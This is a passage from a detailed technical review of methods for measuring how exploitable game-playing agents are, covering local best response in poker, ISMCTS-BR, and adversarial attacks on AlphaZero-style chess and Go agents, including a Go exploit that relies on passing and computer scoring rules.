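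4. For every bet it is allowed to consider, it computes the probability $f$ that the victim would fold, and its own probability $w'$ of winning against the hands that would not fold.
5. It chooses the action with the highest expected value, or folds if no other action has a value above zero.

If the pot contains $P$ chips and LBR needs $k$ chips to match the victim's last bet, the values of calling and of raising by $a$ are

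$$U(\text{call}) = wP - (1-w)k$$

$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\big[w'(P+a) - (1-w')(k+a)\big]$$

Suppose the pot is 4 big blinds, LBR has a 50% chance of winning and there is no bet to match, so calling is the same as checking. Checking is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 big blinds. If a bet of 4 would make the victim fold half the time, and LBR would win 35% of the time when the victim doesn't fold, the bet is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (0.35 × 8 − 0.65 × 4) = 2.1, so LBR bets.

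Because LBR plays legal poker, its average winnings are a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. Lisý and Bowling tested it against several past competition programs, including Slumbot and Act1, which had come second and third in 2016. That year's winner did not take part in the tests. The table shows LBR's winnings in mbb/h. When LBR could bet only in the last two rounds, it checked or called in the first two.

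| Bets LBR could consider | Rounds | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fold or call only) | All | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| 56 sizes | All | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| 56 sizes | Last two | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |
| Pot-sized or all-in | Last two | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |

Each program would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. The three best programs of 2016 had finished within 24 mbb/h of each other, so the competition had again failed to reveal this weakness. Much of the loss came from treating different hands as identical. Even when limited to bets from Hyperborean's own abstract game, LBR won heavily from both tested versions of the program, so it did not need strange bets to win, unlike the robots' adversaries, which had relied on strange behaviour.

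The results depend heavily on which bets LBR may consider and when. Against Slumbot, LBR won five times as much when it had to wait until the third round to use its 56 possible bets. Waiting helps because LBR looks only one action ahead and otherwise bets too early. For example, a best response to a player who always calls is to wait for all the public cards, then go all-in if more likely than not to win. With stacks of 200 big blinds, this earns about 50 big blinds per hand. LBR earned 34 when it could bet in every round and 49 when it could bet only in the last two.

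LBR can fail to beat a program that is still exploitable. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but whose strategy covered only two bet sizes. When LBR was restricted to those sizes, it lost 536 mbb/h, although a full best response with the same options would have won 90 mbb/h. When LBR could use all 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 mbb/h.

This limits what the best-known LBR result can show. *DeepStack* (2017) introduced a poker program that beat a group of 33 professionals by an average of 486 mbb/h. LBR lost at least 350 mbb/h to it in every setting the researchers tried. They concluded that DeepStack either was much less exploitable than earlier programs or had weaknesses that only a more sophisticated search would find. Researchers still use LBR for no-limit hold'em, for example in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*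 (2026).

### How ISMCTS-BR searches

LBR's guess that betting will stop works only in poker. In *Approximate Exploitability*, which first appeared as a preprint in April 2020, Timbers and colleagues replaced this guess with a trained neural network, and the one-step lookahead with Monte Carlo tree search. For each move, the attacker runs a number of simulations:

1. It draws a possible hidden state, such as the victim's cards, based on everything the attacker has seen.
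2. It walks down the search tree from the current position. On the attacker's turns, it picks the move with the highest PUCB score, the sum of average value and exploration bonus that AlphaZero uses.
3. On the victim's turns, it gives the victim's policy the information that the victim would have in this hidden state, and draws a move from the resulting probabilities.
4. At random events, such as the deal of a new card, it draws an outcome with the correct probability.
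5. It stops at the end of the game or at a position that is not yet in the tree. It takes the actual result in the first case and the network's estimate in the second.
6. It adds this value to the running averages along the path.

After the last simulation, the attacker chooses its move based on the visit counts. The search keeps one set of running averages for all game states that look the same to a player, so the attacker can't base its move on cards it has not seen.

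Drawing the hidden state correctly requires Bayes' rule. Write $s$ for what the attacker knows and $h$ for a complete history of the game that is consistent with it, including the hidden cards. Then

$$P(h \mid s) \propto P_{\text{chance}}(h) \prod_{j} \pi_\nu(b_j \mid s_j)$$

where $P_{\text{chance}}(h)$ is the probability of the cards, and the product runs over the victim's past actions $b_j$, each with the information $s_j$ that the victim had at the time. The attacker's own past actions depend only on what it knew, so they have the same probability in every such history and cancel out.

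*Student of Games* (2021) describes an older method, information-set MCTS, that also starts each simulation by drawing a hidden state that fits what the player knows. But it does not weight these states by the victim's behaviour, so, as Timbers and colleagues point out, it does not converge to an exact best response. In chess and Go, where nothing is hidden, there is no hidden state to draw, and the best-response search differs from AlphaZero's only in using the victim's own policy to choose the victim's moves.

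### One simulation in a three-card game

Kuhn poker, a standard toy game, shows why both changes matter. The deck consists of a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. A player may bet one more chip, and the other must then call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

Suppose the attacker holds the queen and the victim has just checked. The victim checks 80% of the time with a jack and 20% of the time with a king. The two cards were equally likely before the check, so the probability that the victim holds the jack is now 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%. If the attacker bets, the victim always calls with a king and calls half the time with a jack, which is a mistake because a jack can never win.

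Suppose the search has already run nine simulations from this position, six in which the attacker checked and three in which it bet. Both moves have an average value of 1/3 chip and a prior of 0.5, and the exploration constant is 1. The next simulation might go as follows:

1. The search draws the victim's card and gets a jack.
2. The PUCB score is 1/3 + 0.5 × 3/7 = 0.55 for checking and 1/3 + 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.71 for betting, so the attacker bets.
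3. The search asks the victim's policy what it would do with a jack when facing a bet. The policy gives equal probabilities to calling and folding, and the search draws a call.
4. The queen beats the jack, and the attacker wins two chips.
5. The average for betting rises from 1/3 over three visits to (1 + 2)/4 = 0.75 over four.

With enough simulations, the average for checking approaches 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 chips. Betting wins one chip when a jack folds and two when a jack calls, which averages 1.5 against a jack, and it loses two against a king. The average for betting approaches 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 chips, so the search learns to bet.

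A search that assumed sensible replies would have every jack fold, so it would value the bet at 0.4 and check instead. A search that used the victim's real replies but treated the two cards as equally likely would value the bet at −0.25 and checking at 0, so it would also check. To exploit this victim, the attacker has to know both which hands the victim checks and how it responds to a bet.

### Training the network

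The network learns from complete games against the victim. For each position, it outputs a value $v$ and a list of move probabilities $p$, and training reduces the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \hat{\pi}^{\top} \log p + \kappa \lVert \theta \rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted value and $z$, the attacker's actual result. The second is small when $p$ matches $\hat{\pi}$, the share of the search's visits that each move received. The third penalizes large network weights $\theta$, and the constant $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty.

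The formula is the same as AlphaZero's, but here every $z$ comes from a game against one fixed opponent, the victim. The network therefore learns how good a position is against the victim, and may give a high value to a position that would be hopeless against anyone else.

### When the victim reveals only its actions

ISMCTS-BR normally needs the probability of each of the victim's actions. If the attacker can see only which action the victim takes, it can use an imitation of the victim, which also helps when the victim is slow to query. Timbers and colleagues suggest that the attacker could instead query the victim many times in the same situation and count how often it takes each action.

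Errors in the estimated probabilities weaken the attack. In the Kuhn poker example, an attacker who wrongly believed the victim checks equally often with jacks and kings would check the queen and give up 0.2 chips. The victim would seem more robust than it is.

Action probabilities are not enough if there are too many possible hidden states, because ISMCTS-BR has to keep a probability for each one. This is easy for the 1,326 possible pairs of cards in hold'em but impossible in some other games. The group suggested that a model that generates plausible moves for the victim might remove this limit.

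### Tests against victims with known weaknesses

The researchers first attacked victims whose exact exploitability they could compute. They used six-card Leduc poker and small versions of Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes, and Scotland Yard, in which detectives chase a fugitive around a map. Some victims moved at random. Others used strategies from CFR+, an algorithm that approaches an equilibrium through repeated passes over the game. The researchers stopped it after ten passes, while the strategy was still flawed. The table shows how much of the exact best response's winnings ISMCTS-BR achieved.

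| Game | Random victim | CFR+ victim, 10 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 98% | – |
| Goofspiel, 4 to 6 cards | 95–97% | 95.7–99.9% |
| Scotland Yard, four small maps | 96–99% | 94.9–99.9% |

The bounds were therefore close to the true values in percentage terms, but only for victims with substantial weaknesses. Against CFR+ strategies with more iterations, ISMCTS-BR also came close in absolute terms, but small errors become large percentages as exploitability approaches zero. These tests are also limited evidence about large games, where ISMCTS-BR fell somewhat short of the maximum even against simple victims. It achieved about 90% of the possible winnings against random play in limit hold'em. It also reached only 90% in chess, where an earlier version of the paper reports that it drew roughly a tenth of its games.

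ISMCTS-BR did better than LBR in most cases. Against a random player in limit hold'em, ISMCTS-BR won 7,960 mbb/h and LBR won 5,690, while an exact best response would have won 8,800. These figures are NashConv values, which add the results from both seats. LBR did slightly better against a player who always calls, winning 2,310 to ISMCTS-BR's 2,270, because its assumption about the rest of the hand is exactly right against that player. In no-limit hold'em, ISMCTS-BR won 47.9 big blinds per hand from a player who mixes calls and raises, about twice LBR's 24.4.

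The earlier version of the paper also shows that a strong opponent can win far less against an agent than a best response would. The team ran CFR+ for 1,000 iterations, which produced a nearly perfect Leduc poker player with an exploitability of about 0.00001. Against an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, this player won only 30% of what a best response could have won.

### Slumbot

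Slumbot was the strongest poker program that ISMCTS-BR attacked. According to *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2020), it looks up every move in a table computed in advance, and won the 2018 competition. Slumbot also beat that paper's reimplementation of DeepStack by 63 mbb/h, even though LBR had lost heavily to the reimplementation.

ISMCTS-BR could fold, call, bet the size of the pot or go all-in, and it won 1,259 mbb/h against Slumbot. That is about one and a quarter big blinds per hand, 25 times the margin that professionals aim for and well above the 750 mbb/h that Slumbot would lose by always folding. Timbers and colleagues compared this with LBR's 2016 results. ISMCTS-BR won more than LBR did when LBR could bet in every round, but far less than the roughly 4,000 mbb/h that LBR won when it could bet only in later rounds. The group took this as a sign that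 LBR depended heavily on tuning by people who knew poker.

However, the 2016 tests and those by Timbers and colleagues used different versions of Slumbot. Slumbot's author had given the team data files from 2016, which they ran with newer code and the settings he thought best matched the original. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, obtained the same strategy as the team, and Slumbot's author confirmed that it differed from the one in the 2016 tests. Against this version, LBR won 1,388 ± 150 mbb/h, and it no longer helped to make LBR wait. ISMCTS-BR thus did about as well as LBR, without needing a rule of thumb about how betting will continue.

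Milec and colleagues developed a method that searches a limited number of moves ahead against the victim's known strategy and assumes that both players play perfectly after that. With the same four options, it won 1,774 ± 137 mbb/h. ISMCTS-BR won only about 70% as much, so its close results in small games did not carry over to no-limit poker.

### The cost of a learned best response

Each experiment in the final paper used roughly 128 of Google's TPU chips to play games and four more to train the network. The team trained for 100,000 steps, an eighth of AlphaZero's 800,000. LBR needs much less computing power. Lisý and Bowling ran 10 to 20 copies of it at a time on a 24-core machine, and 1,000 hands took between half an hour and eight hours.

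Exact calculation is much faster when a game is small enough to allow it. In the earlier version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues reported that computing an exact best response in Leduc poker took 30 microseconds, while their method took 150 seconds, about five million times as long. They saw no strong reason to use an approximation in such games.

Since then, exact measurement has become easier in some larger games. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) released exact exploitability calculations for five such games and used these in over 7,000 training runs. They found that methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or the CFR family did no better than general-purpose algorithms such as PPO. Go and no-limit hold'em remain far too large for this approach.

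### Why the difficulty of learning an exploit matters

Training an attacker also shows how hard a weakness is to find, which calculating exploitability exactly does not. Timbers and colleagues compared two victims in Leduc poker: one that always folded, with an exploitability of 1, and a CFR+ strategy after seven iterations, with an exploitability of 1.01. Their worst-case losses were almost equal, but ISMCTS-BR had a harder time learning to exploit the CFR+ strategy.

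An attacker that starts with random moves will learn almost at once to beat a player who always folds, since it only has to bet every hand. The CFR+ strategy responds to its cards and to the betting, so an attacker has to learn which hands it misplays and how to reach those situations. The difference in learning time matters to a developer who can limit how often attackers play, and Czempin and Gleave later used training time as their measure of robustness.

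How hard a victim is to exploit also depends on the attacker. A developer who had tried only the 2019 attack would have thought the simulated wrestler was robust, even though it lost most of its games to the attack that used the imitator.

A well-hidden weakness is also hard to tell from a small one. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and reports tests in which attackers were trained against versions of Solly from different stages of self-play. The attackers won about 1 unit per round against a version trained for 10,000 steps, but only about 0.25 against more advanced versions. The later versions may have had smaller weaknesses, or the attackers may have failed to find the larger ones.

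Comparing an attacker with the policy it replaces can reveal some failed searches. *NashDreamer* (2026) trains ten attackers with PPO for 3,000 steps each and reports the best result. If even the best attacker earns less against the victim than the policy that normally plays its side, the search has failed, because the attacker could have done better by copying that policy.

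## What the learned best responses found in chess and Go, 2020 to 2022

Timbers and colleagues attacked AlphaZero-style agents in two rounds. The September 2020 preprint of *Approximate Exploitability* reports attacks on one chess agent and one Go agent, which the team had trained with its own reimplementation of AlphaZero. The 2022 conference version omits both results and reports attacks on two new Go agents instead.

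Exploitability separates strong agents from weak ones less well in chess and Go than in poker. Chess and Go involve no chance or hidden information, so if an agent always makes the same move in the same position, an opponent who knows one winning line can repeat it in every game. In the preprint's example, a strong chess agent that loses to one particularly clever line and an agent that always resigns are both maximally exploitable, although the first is obviously the better player. As in poker, the amount of training an attacker needs helps to tell such agents apart.

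### The chess agent of 2020

The chess agent trained on minibatches of 2,048 positions, for a total of 400,000 minibatches according to the preprint's main text or 550,000 according to its appendix. The attacker beat the agent after it had trained for 50,000 minibatches, but not after 100,000 or more. Repeat runs gave similar results.

Timbers and colleagues believed that the later versions were too strong for the attacker to start learning. An attacker with a random network loses every game, so its value network learns to predict a loss in every position. The search then rates all moves as equally bad and distributes its visits according to the policy network's probabilities, so training on those visits does not lead to better moves. The team suggested starting from a network already trained to predict the results of the victim's self-play games, but did not report trying this.

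The victim was a weak chess player. Its policy network alone could not beat Stockfish at level 0, the lowest setting on a strength scale that runs to 20. With search, the agent beat level 5 but nothing stronger, though according to the appendix it was only roughly comparable to level 0. By contrast, the original AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish at full strength.

These results show almost nothing about superhuman chess programs. In the one success, a poor player lost to an opponent trained to beat it. The failures do not show that the later versions were robust, because Stockfish at its higher levels could presumably beat them regularly, so winning responses existed that the attacker did not find. The team also had not tuned the attack for chess, because each experiment needed so much computing power, with runs that used 68 of Google's TPU chips for a day. In the 2022 version, the only chess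 opponent moves at random.

### How computers score Go

The 2020 Go agent was a much better player. After training on 350,000 minibatches of 4,096 positions each, its policy network, playing without search, won every test game against two older programs, GNU Go at level 10 and Pachi with 100,000 simulations. Wang and colleagues later estimated that Pachi at this setting was no better than a 4-dan amateur, a strong club player.

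Timbers and colleagues found that their attacker learned a highly effective exploit against this agent, however many simulations the agent used. More simulations considerably delayed the discovery. But according to the preprint, the wins depended on how computers score the game.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, normally 19 by 19, and capture stones by surrounding them. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board wins. When the game ends, there are often dead stones on the board, which their owner cannot save but the opponent has not captured. Human players remove the stones they agree are dead before counting. If they disagree, they play on until the position is clear, or a referee decides.

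Most Go software skips this step. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the standard computer rule, a player gets one point for every stone of their colour on the board and one for every empty point in a connected empty area that touches only their colour. An empty area that touches both colours counts for nobody.

Here is an example on a 5-by-5 board, with B for black stones, W for white stones and dots for empty points:

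```
. B W . B
. B W . .
. B W . .
. B W . .
. B W . .
```

The black stone in the top right corner is dead, because White can capture it at any time. The table shows the result in three cases, ignoring the bonus points White usually gets for moving second.

| How the game ends | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass, and humans remove the dead stone | 10 | 15 |
| Both pass, and Tromp-Taylor scoring applies | 11 | 5 |
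| White captures the stone before passing, and Tromp-Taylor scoring applies | 10 | 15 |

With human scoring, White gets 5 points for its stones and 10 for the area on the right. With Tromp-Taylor scoring, the corner stone stays on the board. The region of nine empty points on the right then borders both colours, so White gets no points for it and Black wins. White can prevent this by placing stones on the two points next to the corner. These moves don't lower White's score, because a white stone is worth as much as the empty point it fills.

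### The passing exploit

In 2020, the attacker won by getting the victim to end the game in a position of this kind. In the example game in the preprint, the attacker plays black, and the exploit works as follows:

1. The attacker keeps placing stones and does not pass until the board is almost full. Many of its stones are dead by human standards.
2. The victim leaves dead stones on the board, and its value network continues to predict a win.
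3. The victim passes. Its value network rates the pass at 1.0, on a scale where 0 is a certain loss and 1 a certain win.
4. The attacker passes too, which ends the game. The dead stones count, and the attacker wins.

The preprint does not specify who passes first, but the wrong value estimate suggests that the victim does. If the attacker had already passed, the victim's pass would end the game at once, and the search would use the actual result instead of the network's estimate.

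The victim's search ran hundreds of simulations but missed a losing sequence only two moves long. Timbers and colleagues attributed the failure to a wrong value combined with a low prior. The victim's policy network gave passing a very low probability, so passing did not enter the search tree until the very end of the game. When the search did try it, the value network rated the resulting position as a certain win. To correct this, the search had to try the attacker's reply, a second pass, and find that it loses the game for the victim. But the reply's prior also came from the victim's policy network, so it was presumably low as well and the reply got few visits.

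Early errors also affect a move's average value for many visits. Suppose the first 150 visits to the pass return 1, then the search finds the losing reply and every later visit returns 0. After 50 of these later visits, the average is still 150/200 = 0.75. After 500, it is 150/650 = 0.23.

In one position the team examined, the search lowered the value of passing to 0.23. The agent passed anyway because the pass had already collected so many visits. The alternatives must also have had low estimated values or very low priors, since the search would otherwise have shifted visits to them.

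The team's best guess was that the victim had seen boards like these only at the very start of self-play training and had since forgotten that they were losing positions.

Under the match rules, the victim lost games that it might have won by capturing dead stones before passing. The explanation that it had forgotten to do this also implies that it had trained under the same scoring rule. Its prediction of a certain win was therefore a real error, which the attacker provoked using only legal moves. Exploitability depends on the official result, so the defeats count in full by that measure.

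These results are much weaker evidence about the victim's skill at Go. A person who played like the attacker would lose to the victim under human scoring, because the players would remove the dead stones. The exploit does not show that the victim misjudged which stones could survive or that anyone could outplay it in a fight. Timbers and colleagues compared the exploit to a noise image that a classifier labels a dog, rather than a picture of a dog that it labels a car. An attack on KataGo in 2022 also relied on a premature pass.

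### Two Go agents in 2022

For the 2022 version, the team attacked two Go agents that differed in how their value networks had learned. The first, AlphaZero MSE, followed the original AlphaZero and learned to predict the final result $z$ of each game. The second, AlphaZero TD25, learned to predict its own estimate 25 moves later. Writing $v_t$ for the estimate at move $t$, always from the same player's point of view, the two networks minimised

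$$(z - v_t)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (v_{t+25} - v_t)^2$$

When fewer than 25 moves remain, the standard form of the second method uses the final result as well.

Both victims used 800 simulations per move. When the attacker planned ahead, it predicted the victim's moves from the victim's policy network alone, without search, so it planned against a weaker player than the one it faced. Wang and colleagues point out that simulating the victim's full search multiplies the attacker's computation by the victim's number of simulations, which here would have meant a factor of 800.

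| Victim | Games won against the other victim | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero MSE | 23.25% | about 20% |
| AlphaZero TD25 | 76.75% | about 40% |

AlphaZero TD25 was about 207 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero MSE, yet the attacker won twice as many games against it. Timbers and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero MSE was less exploitable, and that a developer who only played the two agents against each other might deploy the more vulnerable one. They also thought that if attackers have little access to an agent, its performance against ordinary opponents may be more important than its worst-case results.

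The comparison shows that the stronger agent was easier for this particular attacker to learn to beat, but not which agent is more exploitable. Win rates of 20% and 40% give lower bounds of −0.6 and −0.2, so neither attack proves any weakness on its own. The best evidence of a weakness in AlphaZero MSE is its record against AlphaZero TD25, which implies an exploitability of at least 2 × 0.7675 − 1 = 0.535 if the two agents took each colour equally often. Since neither agent plays perfectly, the true exploitability of both is probably close to the maximum.

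### Increasing the victim's search step by step

These attackers had faced AlphaZero with 800 simulations per move from their first game. The team then tried a curriculum, a series of training stages of increasing difficulty. The attacker first trained against AlphaZero with 1 simulation per move, then with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800, keeping its network from each stage to the next.

The team suspected that the attacker in chess had nothing to learn from because it never won. A curriculum that increases the victim's search in steps avoids this problem. With a single simulation, the victim plays more or less directly from its policy network, so it is at its weakest and the attacker predicts its moves most accurately. Once the attacker has learned to win, it only has to adapt a working method each time the search increases.

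The 2022 paper reports that the curriculum brought results of "around 90%", but that sentence doesn't give the number of simulations the victim used. Wang and colleagues take two win rates from the accompanying graph, 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 simulations. The two accounts are compatible if the 90% in the text refers to a victim with little or no search. For the victim with 800 simulations, 65% is the better-supported number.

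If the players took each colour equally often, a 90% win rate would mean the victim's exploitability was at least 0.8, while a 65% win rate means it was at least 0.3. Even that proves that the victim was exploitable, which the attacks without a curriculum had not done. The increase from at most 40% to 65% also shows how much the earlier win rates depended on the attacker's training and not just on the strength of its victims.

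The paper does not describe the games the attacker won, so those wins may have depended on passing and scoring, as in 2020. One reason to doubt this is that the earlier attacker found its exploit at every number of simulations, whereas the 2022 attacker lost most of its games at 800 simulations until the team introduced the curriculum. But the victims also differed, so the comparison is inconclusive.

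Timbers and colleagues also do not report how the attacker fared against other opponents. It may have won by exploiting particular mistakes, as the robots that lay on the ground did, or by being a better Go player than its victim. They report that it trained for 100,000 steps, but do not state whether that figure covers all seven stages of the curriculum together. If it does, the attacker trained for only an eighth as long as AlphaZero, which makes it less likely that it was the better player. If each stage lasted 100,000 steps, it trained for almost as long as AlphaZero.

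### How strong the 2022 victim was

Nobody had tested the victim against human players or KataGo, and outsiders could not because DeepMind had not released it, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength from published results. Timbers and colleagues had told them that the agents trained for the full 800,000 steps with the original AlphaZero code and matched the original AlphaZero's strength in internal tests.

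Each estimate is the rating of a player of known strength plus the victim's lead over that player in Elo points. Wang and colleagues then converted the results to the scale used by a world ranking of professionals, on which the best human had 3,845 points at the time.

| Starting point | Assumed level | Victim's lead | Victim's estimated rating | Approximate standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Go, level 10 | 10 to 11 kyu, a casual player | 2,099 | 3,174 | top 300 |
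| Pachi, 100,000 simulations | at most 4-dan amateur | 1,230 | 3,419 | top 100 |
| Pachi, 10,000 simulations | 2-dan amateur | 1,868 | 3,813 | just below the best human |
| Lee Sedol | leading professional | 31 | – | slightly better than Lee Sedol |

The estimates vary so much partly because the gaps are very large. A lead of 1,868 points implies that Pachi would win about one game in 47,000, which no match of ordinary length could confirm. The last estimate depends on a chain of results from AlphaZero through two versions of AlphaGo to Lee Sedol, who lost to AlphaGo four games to one in 2016. It also assumes that AlphaGo's lead over him would have been the same if both had only one second to think, although he had two hours plus extra time in the match.

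All four estimates assume that playing strength is transitive. That assumption is safer here than when predicting the result of an attack, because none of the players in the chain had trained to beat a particular opponent. Wang and colleagues conclude in their main text that the victim was at least as good as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman, but in their appendix they put the lower end at the top 300.

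The victim was also playing far below AlphaZero's full strength. Wang and colleagues calculated that AlphaZero ran about 960,000 simulations per move in its original matches, 1,200 times the victim's 800. With 16,000 simulations, the victim's rating was about 1,040 points higher, which would put it about 370 points above the best human even on the lowest estimate in the table. Timbers and colleagues reported no attack on the agent at that setting.

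## What was known and expected of superhuman game programs by November 2022

In 2020, Gleave called it an open question whether adversarial policies could beat state-of-the-art agents such as AlphaGo. He expected an adversary to beat a neural network playing without tree search, but thought search would make the attack much harder. Other researchers had given reasons to think the best programs would have few exploitable flaws. But Go programmers knew of several situations that superhuman programs misplayed, including some that a beginner would handle correctly.

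### What Gleave and colleagues said about stronger agents

In their 2020 paper, Gleave and colleagues wrote that even apparently strong self-play policies can have serious failures that are hard to find. They mentioned AlphaZero and OpenAI's Dota 2 system only as examples of self-play's success against humans, and did not claim that an adversary could beat either one. Undated slides for a talk by Gleave and colleagues list attacks on state-of-the-art systems as future work.

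In his interview with Filan, Gleave said he thought any agent trained by self-play would probably have weak spots if it could observe enough different things. He gave AlphaGo and AlphaStar as examples of agents trained this way. He reasoned that training could not cover every possible observation, so the network would probably respond badly to some, and an adversary could steer the agent towards those.

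His "suspicion" was that a network alone would be beatable, but he was less sure about agents that search. With Monte Carlo tree search, the adversary would have to fool the network even after the search had explored the consequences of a stupid move. He gave no probabilities and did not rule out a successful attack.

In early 2020, MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* made the robot results sound more general. It called deep reinforcement learning the technique behind AlphaZero and OpenAI Five, and reported that agents trained with it were more vulnerable than previously thought. A reader could easily have concluded that the experiment showed AlphaZero was vulnerable. In his quoted comments, Gleave made the narrower claims that researchers were not evaluating policies comprehensively enough and that deploying them without solving these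 problems could be very serious.

Gleave and his co-authors thought that adversarial policies were difficult to eliminate, but that a larger version of their retraining defence was promising. Gleave told Filan that he did not expect anyone to eliminate the problem completely without using a lot of computing power.

### The argument for worst-case evaluation

Researchers usually judge game-playing agents by their results against other players. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers and colleagues argue that this typically fails to measure how badly an agent can do in the worst case. An agent trained by self-play has experienced only a particular range of play, and another player can take it outside that range with valid moves, either deliberately or by playing badly. By this argument, an agent could fail against a weak opponent who was not trying to confuse it.

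Timbers and colleagues wanted worst-case tests to be used alongside ordinary matches. They presented their results as evidence that deep reinforcement learning can be vulnerable to unfamiliar situations. They made no forecast about KataGo or any other program they had not attacked.

They partly answered the question Gleave had left open. Search made AlphaZero harder to attack, as Gleave had expected, but the attacker still won most of its games at 800 simulations per move. It was still unknown whether an attack could succeed against a clearly superhuman program.

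### The spinning-top argument

In April 2020, another DeepMind team made the most detailed argument that very strong players should be hard to exploit. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that the games people enjoy playing have a common structure, with each game's strategies filling the shape of a spinning top. A strategy's height is its overall strength, and the top's width at that height represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles.

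The spinning top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything else. It is wide in the middle, where players have many styles and each style does well against some and badly against others. It narrows again towards the upper end, where skill matters more and style less.

The team proved that Go contains extremely long cycles, using strategies that identify themselves to each other:

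1. Each strategy has its own number.
2. The two players start by placing stones on opposite halves of the board, and the order in which a player fills its points encodes its number. There are enough possible orders for at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers.
3. Each player reads the other's number and looks up the intended winner in a table that both strategies contain.
4. The intended loser resigns.

The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues place these strategies in the middle of the spinning top because they are very weak but do not lose to everyone.

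However, the same trick works with strong players, such as Gleave's imaginary near-perfect player that resigns to one opponent. Only a perfect player can never be part of a cycle, because nobody beats it. The proof therefore does not show that cycles become rare just below perfect play, where a superhuman program would be, so that claim depends on experiments.

For most of the games they studied, the researchers created about 1,000 agents from standard search programs. They varied how far the programs looked ahead and included some that tried to lose. They worked out how every agent did against every other, then sorted the agents by Nash clustering. This method finds a Nash equilibrium of the table of results and puts every agent that the equilibrium uses into the first cluster. It then removes those agents and repeats with the rest. Earlier clusters are stronger, and a large cluster means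 that many agents of similar strength counter one another.

In all nine real games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II, the largest clusters were in the middle, as the team had predicted. In Colonel Blotto, a game people seldom play for fun, the clusters kept growing as the agents got stronger.

A small example shows how much this picture depends on which agents are included. Suppose player A beats B, C, D and E. B, C and D beat one another in a cycle, and all three beat E. An adversary, F, then joins and beats A but loses to everyone else.

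| Players | First cluster | Second cluster | Third cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without F | A | B, C, D | E |
| With F | A, B, C, D, F | E | – |

Without F, the clusters have the shape of a spinning top. Adding F, a single weak adversary, removes the narrow upper end. Always choosing A is no longer safe, and the equilibrium uses A and F a third of the time each, and B, C and D a ninth of the time each, so the strongest cluster grows from one player to five.

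The Go experiments used boards of only 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 points. The agents had no neural networks, and none had trained to beat a particular opponent. For StarCraft II, the team used 900 agents from AlphaStar's league, which did include exploiters, but cautioned that those results reflect how AlphaStar was trained more than the structure of StarCraft II.

Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated training with a population of agents. They started with weak agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest available agent that could beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, while populations above a certain size almost always reached the strongest agent. Stronger populations have fewer styles to cover, so they need fewer members. An agent with advantages such as built-in search starts higher up the spinning top, where a simpler training method may be enough.

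This would help explain why self-play had worked so well in Go. Wang and colleagues took the argument to imply that results involving players as capable as KataGo should be mostly transitive. If so, anyone who could beat KataGo should also beat the players KataGo beats, and an adversary that plays badly against everyone else should lose to KataGo.

Czarnecki and colleagues did not claim this. They cautioned instead that a learning algorithm that has to beat a given set of opponents may find a very weak strategy that happens to beat them. As examples, they cited the exploits that humans had found in OpenAI Five and the exploiters in AlphaStar's league. They concluded that cycles may cause more trouble for learning algorithms than for human players.

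### Had self-play already removed the easy flaws?

A second reason to expect robustness was that self-play is a search for weaknesses. A program with a flaw that its copies can easily exploit will lose training games and learn to correct the flaw. Wang and colleagues accepted this argument and expected any remaining flaws to be hard to find. The latest KataGo networks at the time of their research had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one high-end graphics processor. The team chose to attack KataGo partly because it seemed unusually hard to exploit.

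Game programs had a parallel in image classifiers, which become more robust when developers train them on adversarial images. Gleave told Filan that some researchers he respected expected adversarial examples to disappear once classifiers matched human accuracy on ordinary photographs. If the same were true of games, superhuman programs should have had few serious flaws.

A program that trains against copies of itself faces opponents with the same blind spots. Gleave suspected that much of self-play consists of exploiting silly mistakes in the current opponent. If neither player discovers how to exploit a mistake, neither has an incentive to correct it. Self-play also gives a learner little time to exploit any one opponent. In Gleave's example, both players might be updated after 100,000 timesteps, far fewer than his team's adversaries had against their fixed victims.

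Both sides could agree that KataGo had weaknesses, because nobody can compute perfect play in Go. They disagreed about how hard those weaknesses would be to find and exploit.

### Known weaknesses in Go programs

Wang and colleagues compiled a list of known weaknesses, mostly from discussions with David Wu, who created KataGo. One involves ladders, often the first tactic beginners learn. In a ladder, a player has only one move that might save some stones, and the opponent has only one reply that keeps threatening them. After each exchange, the pattern repeats one space further along a diagonal. The stones escape if the ladder reaches friendly stones and are lost if it reaches enemy stones or the edge of the board.

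A ladder gives the players almost no choices, but it can last for dozens of moves and depend on a stone on the far side of the board. Programs sometimes misjudge ladders even with thousands of simulations per move, and the mistake can decide the game. To address this, Wu added a hand-written routine that analyses ladders and passes the result to KataGo's network as part of its input.

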